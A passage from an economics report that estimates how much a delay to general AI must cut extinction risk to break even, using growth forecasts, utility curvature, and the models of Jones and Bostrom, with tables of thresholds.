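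The two simulations give a rough check on the share forgone. Past automation came from narrow machines that each took over a few tasks, so the slow simulation resembles a world that keeps using narrow AI. Growth in 2040 is about 2.3 percent in the slow simulation, 13 percent in the fast one, and 2 percent without any acceleration. Narrow tools would then deliver 0.3 of a possible 11 percentage points of extra growth, making the share forgone 0.97 (author's arithmetic), close to the 0.95 from Sytsma's simulations. But Jones and Tonetti do not present the two cases as narrow and general AI, and modern narrow tools may spread faster than tractors and spreadsheets did.

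Jones argues that weak links also delay AI's benefits but may bring its harms forward, because damaging a single link, such as the financial system, can do great harm. If growth speeds up only 15 years after launch, the cost of a ten-year delay over a 40-year horizon is about 43 percent lower than with an immediate speed-up (author's arithmetic: 10 × 20 years instead of 10 × 35).

### How growth could feed on itself

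In the explosive account, general AI removes the weak links. Jones explained in a talk, the San Francisco Fed's *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), that long-run living standards depend on the total number of ideas, because any number of people can use an idea at once. Ideas come from people, so growth usually depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. If AI can do research, companies can increase the number of researchers by building more computers. More ideas raise output, higher output pays for more computers, and more computers produce more ideas.

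Growth can also speed up because machines build more machines. Suppose machines did all the work in an economy with the values Jones and Tonetti use in their model: it has equipment and buildings worth 2.5 years of output, spends 20 percent of output on building more, and loses 5 percent of the stock to wear each year. The stock grows by 3 percent a year at first (0.2 / 2.5 − 0.05). If each machine also becomes 10 percent more productive every year, output grows by 13 percent in the first year. Growth keeps rising as the extra output buys more machines, and it passes 30 percent after about 11 years. These growth figures are this report's own calculations, which leave out land, energy and raw materials.

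The benchmark in this literature is growth near 30 percent a year, about ten times the recent growth of the world economy. Davidson (2021) and Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) both describe how such growth could follow if AI automates production and research. According to Karger and colleagues' summary, Erdil and Besiroglu gave it roughly even odds by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. They also listed obstacles, including regulation, physical limits and the difficulty of making AI do what people want.

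Company leaders have made forecasts between these extremes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has predicted that US growth will rise from 2 percent a year to between 10 and 15 percent. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust*, an opinion piece, reports this without giving a date or a method. It also mentions Elon Musk's forecast that AI will soon double US growth to more than 4 percent.

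Bayesian Investor, the blogger whose estimates of a pause appeared earlier, forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to a talk by Jones. The blogger bases this on an expectation that robots will do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030, because robot software now learns well enough and the remaining problems are mostly ordinary hardware engineering. Energy and other physical limits would still slow growth, but a shortage of human labour would not.

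Jones and Tonetti's model allows this outcome. They summarise the strength of the feedback in a number, Φ. The simplest equation with the same behaviour is

growth rate of X = g × X^(Φ − 1)

where X is income relative to its starting level and g is the initial growth rate. If Φ is below 1, growth in this equation fades as income rises. If it is above 1, every rise in income raises the growth rate further, and income becomes infinite after 1 / ((Φ − 1) × g) years. The fast simulation has a Φ of 2.06 and initial growth of 4.2 percent, which gives 23 years. The full model takes about 40, and the difference is the time needed to automate the last weak links.

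In the slow simulation, Φ is 0.95, just short of the threshold. Long-run growth is still 19 percent a year because a growing population keeps adding to the feedback, but the economy takes more than a century to get near that rate. If 3 percent of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

### What would tell the two accounts apart?

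Output data don't yet show which forecasts are right. US GDP grew by an average of 2.4 percent a year from 2021 to 2025, and TFP grew by about 1 percent a year over the five years to 2025, according to Karger and colleagues. The information-technology boom of the late 1990s raised yearly TFP growth by about 0.65 percentage points. The recent averages show no AI effect of that size, and Karger and colleagues write that AI's effect on the whole economy is still hard to separate from normal fluctuations.

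Slow growth so far fits the weak-links account but does not refute the other account. It does count against the dates in the fast simulation, which has income per person growing by more than 4 percent a year from 2020. Bayesian Investor answers that AI became general enough to matter only about a decade ago and has not yet spread far enough to show up in growth data. The data series Jones uses end between 2017 and 2023, before most companies had adopted AI.

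Growth over the next few years would be more informative. To rise from 2.4 percent in 2026 to 30 percent in 2040 at a steady proportional pace, annual growth would have to double roughly every four years and reach about 5 percent by 2030 (author's arithmetic). If growth were still near 2.5 percent in 2030, the rest of the rise would have to happen within a decade. Slow growth until then would be much weaker evidence about whether growth explodes in the 2050s, because in the slow simulation the paths with complete and incomplete automation are almost identical for 75 years.

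The tasks AI can do will test these forecasts earlier than GDP will. Jones and Tonetti list work that they expect people to do for at least several more decades, such as calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at whichever of these tasks growth requires. On this view, patient care could remain hard to automate without slowing factories and power plants. A robot that rewires old buildings cheaply would therefore be strong evidence for fast growth, and one that can wire only new factories would be weaker evidence.

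The opinion piece in The Korea Times argues that AI may double productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, but that these industries make up only about 20 percent of the US and British economies, so output would rise by 20 percent at most. It expects little change in child care, elderly care, construction and hospitality. This argument fails if general-purpose robots arrive, since construction and much of hospitality are physical work, though people might not accept robots in child care.

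Spending on computers is evidence about σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If tasks are poor substitutes, a task that becomes much cheaper takes up a smaller share of spending, even though people do more of it. Jones told the San Francisco Fed that computers' share of US GDP has fallen from about 3 percent to 2 percent over 25 years, while the number of computers has grown enormously. If the share of GDP spent on AI services keeps rising as they get cheaper, σ is probably higher than Jones and Tonetti assume. Spending on new data centres is poor evidence about σ because it reflects investors' expectations. Bayesian Investor thinks σ hardly matters once machines can do every task that growth depends on, which is true in the model.

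Dominic Coey raises a different problem in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). In Jones and Tonetti's model, each discovery improves machines at every task in the same proportions, but companies have strong reasons to direct research at whatever is holding them back. The model also has no separate category for discoveries that improve AI itself, and no digital workers whose numbers can grow as fast as investment allows. Coey admits that nobody has yet built a better model.

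He also doubts that research will stay as hard as it has been. In the model, each time the stock of ideas doubles, the economy needs eight times as much research to keep ideas growing at the same rate. If AI helped scientists enough to reduce that to four times, Φ in the slow simulation would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would eventually explode (author's arithmetic, changing the parameter φ from −2 to −1). Evidence about how much AI speeds up research is therefore especially valuable. A laboratory that made more discoveries on the same budget would be evidence of a speedup, but a rise in the number of papers would not.

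The weak-links results also depend on ChatGPT's estimates of when tasks were automated. To measure how many tasks machines had taken over since 1950, Jones and Tonetti asked it to list the tasks in each industry and date their automation, a step they call "heroic". If automation was actually half as fast, their lower estimate of how much faster machines improve than workers falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. We could then learn little from this history about how quickly automation raises growth.

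The two sides agree more than their forecasts suggest. Jones and Tonetti accept that growth explodes in their model once machines can do every task, and Jones has said he expects AI to change things profoundly over 25 years, though perhaps not over five. Bayesian Investor accepts the model but disputes the dates. The dates matter a great deal for a ten-year delay, because postponing the same eventual growth loses far less if it was going to arrive late.

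### Turning the forecasts into inputs

The break-even formula takes either a level gain, G, or extra growth, e. If a forecast gives extra growth for only ten years, the table below converts it into the resulting level gain. For example, the OECD's top figure of 1.3 points a year leaves a gain of 14 percent after ten years. If the same 1.3 points lasted for the full 40-year horizon, a delay would cost about three times as much (author's arithmetic, assuming a ten-year delay and half the gain forgone).

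To isolate AI's effect, the table subtracts a baseline from forecasts of total growth, using 2 percent a year for the United States and 3 percent for the world. For the survey figures, the baseline is each group's own overall forecast. A forecast of 13 percent growth in 2040 gives the rate reached by that year, so counting 11 extra points for every year from launch would overstate the loss from delay. The rows for Jones and Tonetti's simulations come from the May 2026 slides. The conversions are the author's arithmetic. The rows are ordered from level gains to extra growth.

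| Forecast | Published figure | Conversion | Input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu, 2025 | GDP 1.1–1.6% higher after 10 years | none needed | G = 0.011–0.016 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025 | GDP 1.5% higher by 2035, 3.7% by 2075 | none needed | G = 0.015, later 0.037 |
| Jones and Tonetti, free software | GDP 2% higher, no date | none needed | G = 0.02 |
| OECD, 2025 | 0.4–1.3 points a year for 10 years | 1.004¹⁰ − 1 to 1.013¹⁰ − 1 | G = 0.04–0.14 |
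| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | 0.5–1.3 points a year for 10 years | 1.005¹⁰ − 1 to 1.013¹⁰ − 1 | G = 0.05–0.14 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023, world | GDP 7% higher | none needed | G = 0.07 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023, United States | 1.5 points a year for 10 years | 1.015¹⁰ − 1 | G = 0.16 |
| Jones and Tonetti, all cognitive work | GDP 18% higher, no date | none needed | G = 0.18 |
| Jones, slow simulation | income 15% above trend in 2060 | 1.15^(1/40) − 1 | e = 0.35 points |
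| Karger and colleagues, economists, rapid AI | 3.5% a year in 2045–49 | 3.5 − 2.5 | e = 1.0 point |
| Karger and colleagues, AI experts, rapid AI | 5.3% a year in 2045–49 | 5.3 − 3.0 | e = 2.3 points |
| Jones, fast simulation | 7.3% in 2030, 13% in 2040 | 7.3 − 2 and 13 − 2 | e = 5.3, later 11 points |
| Amodei | 10–15% a year, no date | 10 − 2 to 15 − 2 | e = 8–13 points |
| Davidson, 2021; Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023 | about 30% a year, world | 30 − 3 | e = 27 points |
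| Bayesian Investor, 2026 | at least 30% a year by 2040 | 30 − 2 | e = at least 28 points |

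## How does the value of extra income change the threshold?

The harm from a delay depends on how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. Under forecasts of 10 or 30 percent growth, a delay would forgo a great deal of income, but most of that income would arrive after people were already rich.

Curvature, written γ (gamma), measures how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. When γ is 1, known as log utility, a 10 percent raise is worth the same to everyone, as the growth formula assumed. When γ is 2, the raise is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and when γ is 3, a quarter as much. Platypus Economics compares high curvature to eating pizza, where the first slice keeps you alive and the fifth barely makes you better off.

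### The most that income can add

Jones writes the well-being a person gets from a year of life as

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), or ū + log c if γ = 1

Consumption, c, is measured relative to today's US average, so c is 1 today. Being dead has a utility of zero. The constant ū makes being alive better than being dead, and Jones sets it so that a year of life today is worth 6 years of consumption. So ū is 6 when γ is 1, 7 when γ is 2 and 6.5 when γ is 3.

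When γ is 2, the formula becomes 7 − 1/c. A year of life is worth 6 years of today's consumption at today's income, 6.9 at ten times that income and 6.99 at a hundred times. The value never exceeds 7, so extra income can add at most one year of today's consumption to the value of each year of life. For any γ above 1, the most it can add is 1/(γ − 1) years, which is half a year when γ is 3 and two years when γ is 1.5. When γ is 1 or less, there is no limit. With log utility (γ = 1), each tenfold rise in income adds another 2.3 years.

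### What is the right curvature?

The value of a statistical life provides some evidence about γ. In Jones's formula, the value of a life differs by γ + 1/v percent for each 1 percent difference in income, where v is the value of a life-year (author's derivation, as are the figures in the rest of this paragraph). At today's v of 6, that is γ + 0.17. The OECD and WHO-led studies described earlier assume that the value of a life rises in proportion to income, which implies a γ of 0.83. OECD advises analysts to test a steeper rise of 1.5 percent for every 1 percent of income, which implies a γ of 1.33. If γ were 2, an American who consumed half the average would value a life at only about a fifth of the average figure.

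That evidence points to lower curvature than economists usually assume in work on AI risk. According to Jones, a large literature in macroeconomics uses γ values of 1 or more. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) compare futures in which AI takes over. They find that society should pay a great deal to avoid extinction, and that it may be best not to build such AI if the risk cannot fall to zero. They consider their level of curvature realistic and write that only unbounded well-being, which occurs when γ is 1 or less, would overturn this result.

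Studies of the value of life are weak evidence about γ because they compare people who differ in more than income. Economists also estimate γ from how people save and take financial risks, which can give different answers. More importantly, nobody has observed people a hundred times richer than today's Americans. Someone who expects future wealth to buy new kinds of experience has a reason to use a γ near 1, while someone who expects it to buy more of the same should use 2 or more.

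### The ten-year delay again

The table uses the earlier example of a ten-year delay that forgoes half of eight points of extra growth, counted over 40 years without discounting. The last four columns give the break-even risk reduction in percentage points at different initial risks. They use the exact condition, which includes the credit for facing the risk later. All figures are the author's calculations.

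| Curvature (γ) | Cost in years of consumption | 1% risk | 5% risk | 10% risk | 20% risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.83 | 18.4 | 7.5 (impossible) | 6.1 (impossible) | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 14.0 | 5.8 (impossible) | 4.5 | 2.8 | −0.5 |
| 1.33 | 8.5 | 3.6 (impossible) | 2.3 | 0.7 | −2.6 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 1.6 (impossible) | 0.3 | −1.3 | −4.6 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 0.6 | −0.7 | −2.4 | −5.7 |

Raising the curvature parameter γ from 0.83 to 3 cuts the cost of the delay by a factor of about 11. The value of the lives at stake falls only from 317 to 257 years of consumption, because most of it comes from being alive at all. γ therefore affects the threshold mainly through the cost. If the initial risk is 10 percent, a delay must remove nearly half of it to be worthwhile when γ is 0.83, but when γ is 2, the delay is worthwhile even if the risk rises by a percentage point.

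### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

Jones used the same function in *The AI Dilemma* (released in 2023 and published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024) to ask how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for growth. In the simpler of the paper's two models, society can run an advanced AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. After society switches the AI off, consumption stays at its new level.

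Running the AI for another year raises consumption by 10 percent in every later year, but it also carries a 1 percent chance of losing all of those years, each worth v years of consumption. The extra year is worthwhile as long as 0.01 × v is less than 0.10, so society should stop when v reaches 10. v starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, so when to stop depends on how fast v rises.

With log utility, v rises by 1 each time consumption grows 2.7-fold, so raising v from 6 to 10 takes a 55-fold increase in consumption, or 40 years of 10 percent growth. The chance of extinction over those 40 years is about 33 percent. For comparison, US income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870.

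When γ is 2, v rises linearly with consumption and reaches 10 once consumption is 57 percent higher. That takes 4.5 years, with a 4 percent chance of extinction. When γ is 3, society stops after 2.4 years, with a 2 percent chance of extinction.

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the best time to stop using the AI is when v reaches 5. Since v is already 6, the best choice is never to use it, even with log utility. The log utility result changes quickly between 1 and 2 percent. At 1.5 percent a year, society would run the AI for less than seven years and accept a 10 percent chance of extinction (author's arithmetic).

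The simple model leaves out ordinary growth, so people can get richer only by using the AI. The Effective Altruism Forum post *The AI Dilemma* adds 2 percent yearly growth once the AI is off. With near-log utility and a 1 percent yearly risk, this cuts the best running time from 37 years to 15. The accepted chance of extinction falls from about 31 percent to about 14 percent (author's arithmetic). With this growth and a γ of 2 or 3, it is best never to use the AI, because people would get richer without it and have less reason to risk their lives.

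### The risk cutoffs, with and without longer lives

In Jones's fuller model, society decides once whether to launch the AI. Launching it kills everyone at once with some probability and otherwise raises growth permanently. If society never launches it, income keeps growing at 2 percent a year. The cutoff is the highest probability of extinction at which launching is still the better choice. Jones considers two cases for growth if everyone survives, 10 percent a year and an immediate singularity, in which income becomes infinite at launch.

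He also considers an AI that halves the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives all the cutoffs.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Singularity | Singularity and half the deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

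With γ at 2 or 3, infinite income is worth little more than 10 percent growth. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, 2024), Jones says that 10 percent growth "would be just as good as a singularity." That is roughly true when γ is high, but near log utility (γ = 1), moving from 10 percent growth to infinite income raises the cutoff from 35 to 93 percent. If γ is 1 or less, people should accept any risk of extinction short of certainty in exchange for infinite income. Jones finds this unappealing, which is one reason to prefer a γ above 1.

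Longer lives raise the cutoffs so much because extra income loses value as people get richer, while an extra year of life does not. Jones writes that deaths prevented and deaths from extinction are in the same units. If a fixed number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans, a planner who adds up everyone's well-being would accept up to a 50 percent chance of extinction for that benefit alone.

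In the fuller model, people could accept a 25 percent chance of extinction in return for halving the death rate, even if extra income adds nothing (author's arithmetic). The model discounts future well-being at 1 percent a year on top of the death rate, so halving the death rate lowers the total rate from 2 percent to 1.5. This makes the future a third more valuable, and a 25 percent chance of losing it cancels that gain. This is why both cutoffs for γ = 3 are close to 26 percent. When extra income adds this little, the size of the medical benefit matters more than the growth forecast, and so do deaths during a delay, which the next section covers.

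Lowering the 1 percent rate to −0.45 percent gives future generations far more weight. This cuts the singularity cutoffs to 3.1 percent for γ = 2 and 0.9 percent for γ = 3. If AI also halves deaths, the lower rate instead raises both cutoffs to about 91 percent. The calculations below keep Jones's 1 percent.

### Launching later instead of never

Jones's cutoffs compare launching general AI with never launching it, but a delay only postpones the launch. To adapt the model to a delay, the calculation below gives people D years of ordinary growth before they face the risk. It assumes a singularity, γ = 2 and no effect on the death rate, and keeps Jones's other values. The figures in this section are the author's arithmetic unless a source is named.

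A singularity gives people a well-being of 7 every year. At a total discount rate of 2 percent, this is worth 7 / 0.02 = 350 years of consumption. Without AI, people fall short of 7 by 1/c each year. Ordinary growth shrinks the shortfall by 2 percent a year and discounting by another 2 percent, so the total discounted shortfall is 1 / 0.04 = 25. Never launching is therefore worth 350 - 25 = 325, and the cutoff is 25 / 350, or 7.1 percent, the same as Jones's.

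Let q = e^(−0.02D), which is the weight that discounting gives to an event D years away. During the delay people lose 25 × (1 − q²) years of consumption. A catastrophe at the end of the delay would destroy 350 × q. Putting both into the exact condition from earlier gives

break-even risk reduction = (1 − q²) / (14q) − p₀ × (1 − q) / q

The threshold is the lost income divided by the value at stake, minus a credit for facing the risk later. For a one-year delay, people lose 0.98 years of consumption and the value at stake is 343, so the first term is 0.29 percentage points. If the initial risk is 10 percent, the credit is 0.20 points, which leaves a threshold of about 0.08 points.

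| Initial risk | One-year delay | Ten-year delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.29 (impossible) | 2.9 (impossible) |
| 1% | 0.27 | 2.7 (impossible) |
| 5% | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.7 |
| 20% | −0.12 | −1.6 |

The one-year threshold reaches zero at an initial risk of about 14 percent. Above that, waiting a year is better than launching now even if the risk does not fall. For a ten-year delay, the threshold reaches zero at 13 percent.

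These thresholds are small for a technology that makes everyone infinitely rich. People lose at most one year of consumption per year of delay, and they catch up fully once the singularity arrives. With 10 percent growth instead, the threshold for a one-year delay is 0.20 percentage points when the initial risk is very low and about zero when it is 10 percent.

Curvature changes the results for a singularity too. At an initial risk of 10 percent, a one-year delay must reduce the risk by 1.7 percentage points if γ is 1.01 and by 0.5 percentage points if it is 1.33. If γ is 3, the delay is worthwhile even if it does not reduce the risk.

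The break-even figure compares two launch dates, but at high risk never launching may be better than either. With an initial risk of 10 percent, launching now is worth 0.9 × 350 = 315 years of consumption, and so is launching after a ten-year delay that cuts the risk by 0.7 points. Never launching is worth 325. For a launch after ten years to beat that, the risk would have to fall by more than 4.2 points, to below 5.8 percent. This cutoff is lower than today's 7.1 percent because people would be 22 percent richer by then and would gain less from AI.

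Waiting without any progress on safety can therefore be worse than launching now or never launching. If the risk stays at 10 percent, the value of the future falls as the delay gets longer, reaches its lowest point at about 18 years, and then rises. A delay of more than 46 years is better than launching now. So if researchers have no realistic way to reduce a 10 percent risk, the better choice in this model is to give up general AI or wait for a very long time.

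The Forum post described above seems to contradict these results, because its six-month pause helps only when curvature is low. This happens because its planner can switch the AI off. Under Jones's simple stopping rule, with 30 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, society runs the AI for 80 years if utility is log and faces a 55 percent chance of extinction. When γ is 2, society stops after five years and faces a 5 percent chance. A pause that cuts the risk of each year of use by a tenth therefore removes much more risk in the log case. But if general AI brings one large risk at launch and nobody can switch it off afterwards, people face the same risk at any curvature, and high curvature only reduces the welfare lost by delaying.

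The post also calculates the best pause length if the yearly risk falls steadily during the pause. At a decline of 10 percent a year, a 5-year pause lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.6 percent, and a 13-year pause lowers it to 0.27 percent. In August 2025 its author reported a coding error that had hidden some cases in which a pause is the best choice, so the original table understates the case for pausing.

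### What the models leave out

Jones says the paper does not try to give an exact answer about whether to stop AI, and he calls his yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent "completely made up". He chose 10 percent growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt. The models also leave out safety spending, which he notes may lower the risk. In the 2024 SIEPR article, he cautions that the results are neither predictions nor recommendations.

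Some readers have missed those warnings. After Anthropic hired Jones, the Ukrainian magazine Focus reported in *"Прийнятна" 33-відсоткова ймовірність вимирання людства* that he considers a 33 percent chance of human extinction acceptable. That number comes from one of six combinations in the simple model, log utility with a 1 percent yearly risk. In three of the other five, the best choice is never to use the AI.

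Platypus Economics reported in September 2026 that Jones had moved to Anthropic. He went to its research arm, the Anthropic Institute, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force* (2026). An AI developer has an interest in how people weigh growth against risk, but anyone can check the results using the published formulas. The cutoffs for γ of 2 or 3 are also low enough to count against launching at the risks many AI researchers fear, unless AI greatly extends life.

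Jones's model has no extinction risk without AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, criticise models in which standing still carries no risk. If dangerous technologies already exist, progress can lower the total risk by bringing solutions sooner and making people rich enough to spend more on safety. The same objection applies to a delay. If nuclear weapons carried a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction that general AI would remove, each year of delay would add about 0.1 percentage points to the break-even risk reduction (author's arithmetic). With γ at 2 and a singularity, that would raise the one-year threshold at 10 percent risk from 0.08 to about 0.18 points. Narrow AI might remove some of that danger during the delay, which would reduce this increase.

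The choice also depends on income. In the simple model with γ = 2 and a 1 percent yearly risk, someone who consumes half the US average would want to run the AI for about 11 years and accept an 11 percent chance of extinction, while someone at twice the average would never turn it on (author's arithmetic). Jones told SIEPR that poorer countries might tolerate more risk for this reason, and that entrepreneurs who design AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person.

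The same formula fails for the poorest people. When γ is 2, a year of life is worth 7c − 1 years of a person's own consumption, where c is that consumption divided by the $40,000 average. This value falls below one at about $11,400 a year and below zero at about $5,700 (author's arithmetic). A negative value would mean that someone living on $5,000 a year is worse off than dead, which is absurd. Jones chose ū to match an average American, so a calculation for the whole world needs either a lower γ or a different ū for poorer people. A lower γ raises the break-even figure, as the table for the ten-year delay shows.

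## What if the delay also costs lives?

General AI might cure diseases as well as raise incomes. If so, some people would die during a delay who could otherwise have been cured. The sections above cover only lost income, except for Jones's result that people would accept far more risk for an AI that halves the death rate.

### The death-rate bar

About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom. That is about 62 million a year, or 0.76 percent of the world's 8.2 billion people. If general AI would end all these deaths at once, launching it a year later would let 0.76 percent of people die. Cutting the chance of extinction by 0.76 percentage points would save the same number on average, so a one-year delay has to cut the risk by at least that much to break even. A ten-year delay has to cut it by about 7.6 points, which is impossible if the initial risk is only 5 percent. The calculations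 under this heading are this report's own.

At the base value of 240 years of consumption per life, those deaths are equivalent to losing 1.8 years of consumption per person for each year of delay. Sytsma's median estimate of the income lost in a one-year delay was 0.6 years of consumption per person. So if general AI would end all deaths, the lives lost to delay would count for about three times as much as the lost income.

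General AI would probably prevent only some deaths, and narrow medical AI would prevent some of those anyway. Call the first share f and the second n. The bar is then

0.76 × f × (1 − n) percentage points per year of delay

If general AI would prevent half of all deaths and narrow tools would prevent a quarter of those deaths, the break-even risk reduction is 0.28 percentage points. Nobody has measured either share. Narrow AI may do better in medicine than in the economy as a whole, because a drug company can use separate tools to predict protein structures, read scans and choose patients for trials. In that case, a delay would give up a smaller share of the lives general AI could save than of the income it could add.

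Cures also take time to reach people. If general AI's medicine arrived 20 years after launch, a one-year delay would push it to year 21, and a year's worth of preventable deaths would still occur. The lag therefore affects the timing of the extra deaths more than their number. But it also gives narrow tools 20 more years to find the same cures, which raises n. Discounting future lives at 3 percent a year would also lower the break-even risk reduction from 0.76 to 0.42 points.

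Counting deaths gives an 85-year-old's death the same weight as a child's. That is reasonable if general AI would make the 85-year-old young again. If it would only give people who are about to die another ten years each, a delay would take ten years of life from each person who dies during it, while extinction would take an average of 40 years from each person. The break-even risk reduction would then fall to about 0.19 percentage points.

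The bar also helps interpret the trade-offs people propose when they argue about pausing AI. If someone says a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points, and also thinks general AI would end all deaths, they must consider extinction about 7.6 times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive. At 0.01 points, the factor is 76. Someone who requires a full point probably counts lost income too.

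### How much risk does Bostrom's model accept?

Bostrom makes the most detailed case that delay leads to deaths. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people already alive. An impersonal view would also count the generations who will exist only if humanity survives. Bostrom leaves that view for later work, though his 2003 paper argued that it could justify very long delays.

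His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching kills everyone with probability p, it raises life expectancy when

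(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any p below 97 percent. If superintelligence would only raise remaining life expectancy from 40 to 60 years, the cutoff falls to 33 percent. Bostrom also considers better lives as well as longer ones. If life after launch is twice as good, the two cutoffs rise to 98.6 and 66.7 percent.

Bostrom adds in a footnote that p can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. A misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so he says the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher than the cutoff.

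The 97 percent figure also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. If only a tenth of people did, average life expectancy after launch would be 176 years, and the cutoff would fall to 77 percent (author's arithmetic: 1 − 40/176). Most people would then risk their lives for a benefit that only others receive.

In a second model, society can delay general AI while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. The table shows the length of delay that gives people alive today the longest expected life. In each cell, the first figure uses no discounting, and the second discounts future years of life at 3 percent a year.

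| Yearly fall in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | now / now | now / now | now / never | now / never | now / never |
| 0.1% | now / now | now / now | now / 142 years | now / 612 years | 17 / 784 years |
| 1% | now / now | now / now | now / 29 years | 14 / 76 years | 31 / 93 years |
| 10% | now / now | 8 months / 2.6 years | 9.4 / 11.3 years | 13.8 / 15.8 years | 15.5 / 17.4 years |
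| 50% | 7 / 8 months | 2.6 / 2.6 years | 3.9 / 3.9 years | 4.6 / 4.6 years | 4.8 / 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 / 8 months | 1.3 / 1.3 years | 1.7 / 1.7 years | 1.9 / 1.9 years | 2.0 / 2.0 years |
| 99% | 6 / 6 months | 10 / 10 months | 12 / 12 months | 1.1 / 1.1 years | 1.1 / 1.1 years |

At an initial risk of 1 percent, launching immediately is optimal in the model unless the risk falls by 99 percent a year, and even then the wait is under two months. The paper lists a wait of 14.3 years for an initial risk of 95 percent that falls by 1 percent a year. A reader pointed out that this should be about 31 years, which is also the result of the formula in the paper's first appendix.

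When the risk falls very fast, a short wait removes most of it. When it falls very slowly, waiting gains little, so people may as well accept the risk while more of them are alive to benefit. The longest waits come when the risk falls at an intermediate rate or starts out extreme.

Discounting matters most when safety progress is slow. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the centuries after a successful launch count for little, and the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching falls from 97 to about 44 percent (author's arithmetic). The first row therefore shows "never" at 50 percent risk.

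### The break-even figure implied by the model

Bostrom gives optimal launch dates, but his model also implies a break-even risk reduction for each extra year of waiting. The calculations in this section are this report's, not Bostrom's.

Let m be the yearly death rate before launch, p the current risk, and L the life expectancy after a successful launch. Waiting another year gives people one more year of ordinary life. It also means that a fraction m of them die before launch, and each of those people loses the (1 − p) × L years that launching would have offered on average. If the risk falls by x during the year, the survivors gain x × L years. The gains and losses balance when 1 + x × L = m × (1 − p) × L, which gives

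x = m × (1 − p) − 1 / L

Differentiating the formula for expected life-years in Bostrom's Appendix A gives the same condition. The appendix sets m to 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year, and L to 1,400 years. The break-even fall in risk is therefore about 2.4 percentage points a year when the risk is low and 1.9 points when it is 20 percent. It is smaller at higher risk because people who die during the delay lose less when the launch is more likely to have killed them anyway.

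The table of waits fits this. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, it first drops by about 2.1 points a year, just above the 1.9-point threshold. After eight months, the drop has slowed to 1.96 points a year and the threshold has risen to the same level, so the wait ends.

These thresholds are about three times the death-rate bar because the actual death rate is 0.76 percent, less than a third of the 2.5 percent in the model. Bostrom chose 1/40 because it gives people the right average of 40 remaining years. But a constant death rate applies the same risk every year, while most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. The model therefore greatly overstates deaths in the first years of a delay. The table below shows the break-even fall in risk, in percentage points, for a one-year delay, using 0.76 percent instead of 2.5 percent and keeping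 everything else the same.

| Current risk | 2.5% death rate | 2.5%, discounted at 3% | 0.76% death rate | 0.76%, discounted at 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 2.3 | 2.2 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| 20% | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.54 | −0.06 |
| 50% | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0.31 | −1.2 |

If the risk is 1 percent, a one-year delay cannot meet the 2.4-point thresholds, because it cannot reduce the risk by more than 1 point. With the actual death rate and no discounting, a one-year delay has to reduce the risk by 0.5 to 0.7 points to break even, for any risk up to 20 percent. With discounting, the threshold reaches zero at a risk of about 18 percent, and above that a one-year delay is better than launching now even if safety research achieves nothing.

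The correction also lengthens the best waits. For a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the undiscounted wait rises from eight months to about 11 years. For a 5 percent risk that halves each year, it rises from seven months to about 2.4 years. For a 5 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, launching now is still best.

The 11-year figure is an upper limit. People alive today have 40 years left on average, so their death rate must eventually rise above 2.5 percent as they age. Bostrom's rate is therefore too high for a delay of a few years but may be about right on average over several decades, which makes his shortest waits the least reliable.

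If general AI extended remaining life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the death rate Bostrom uses would give a threshold of 0.8 percentage points a year at low risk. The threshold is very high only if the death rate is high and general AI cures ageing.

### Better lives and other medicine

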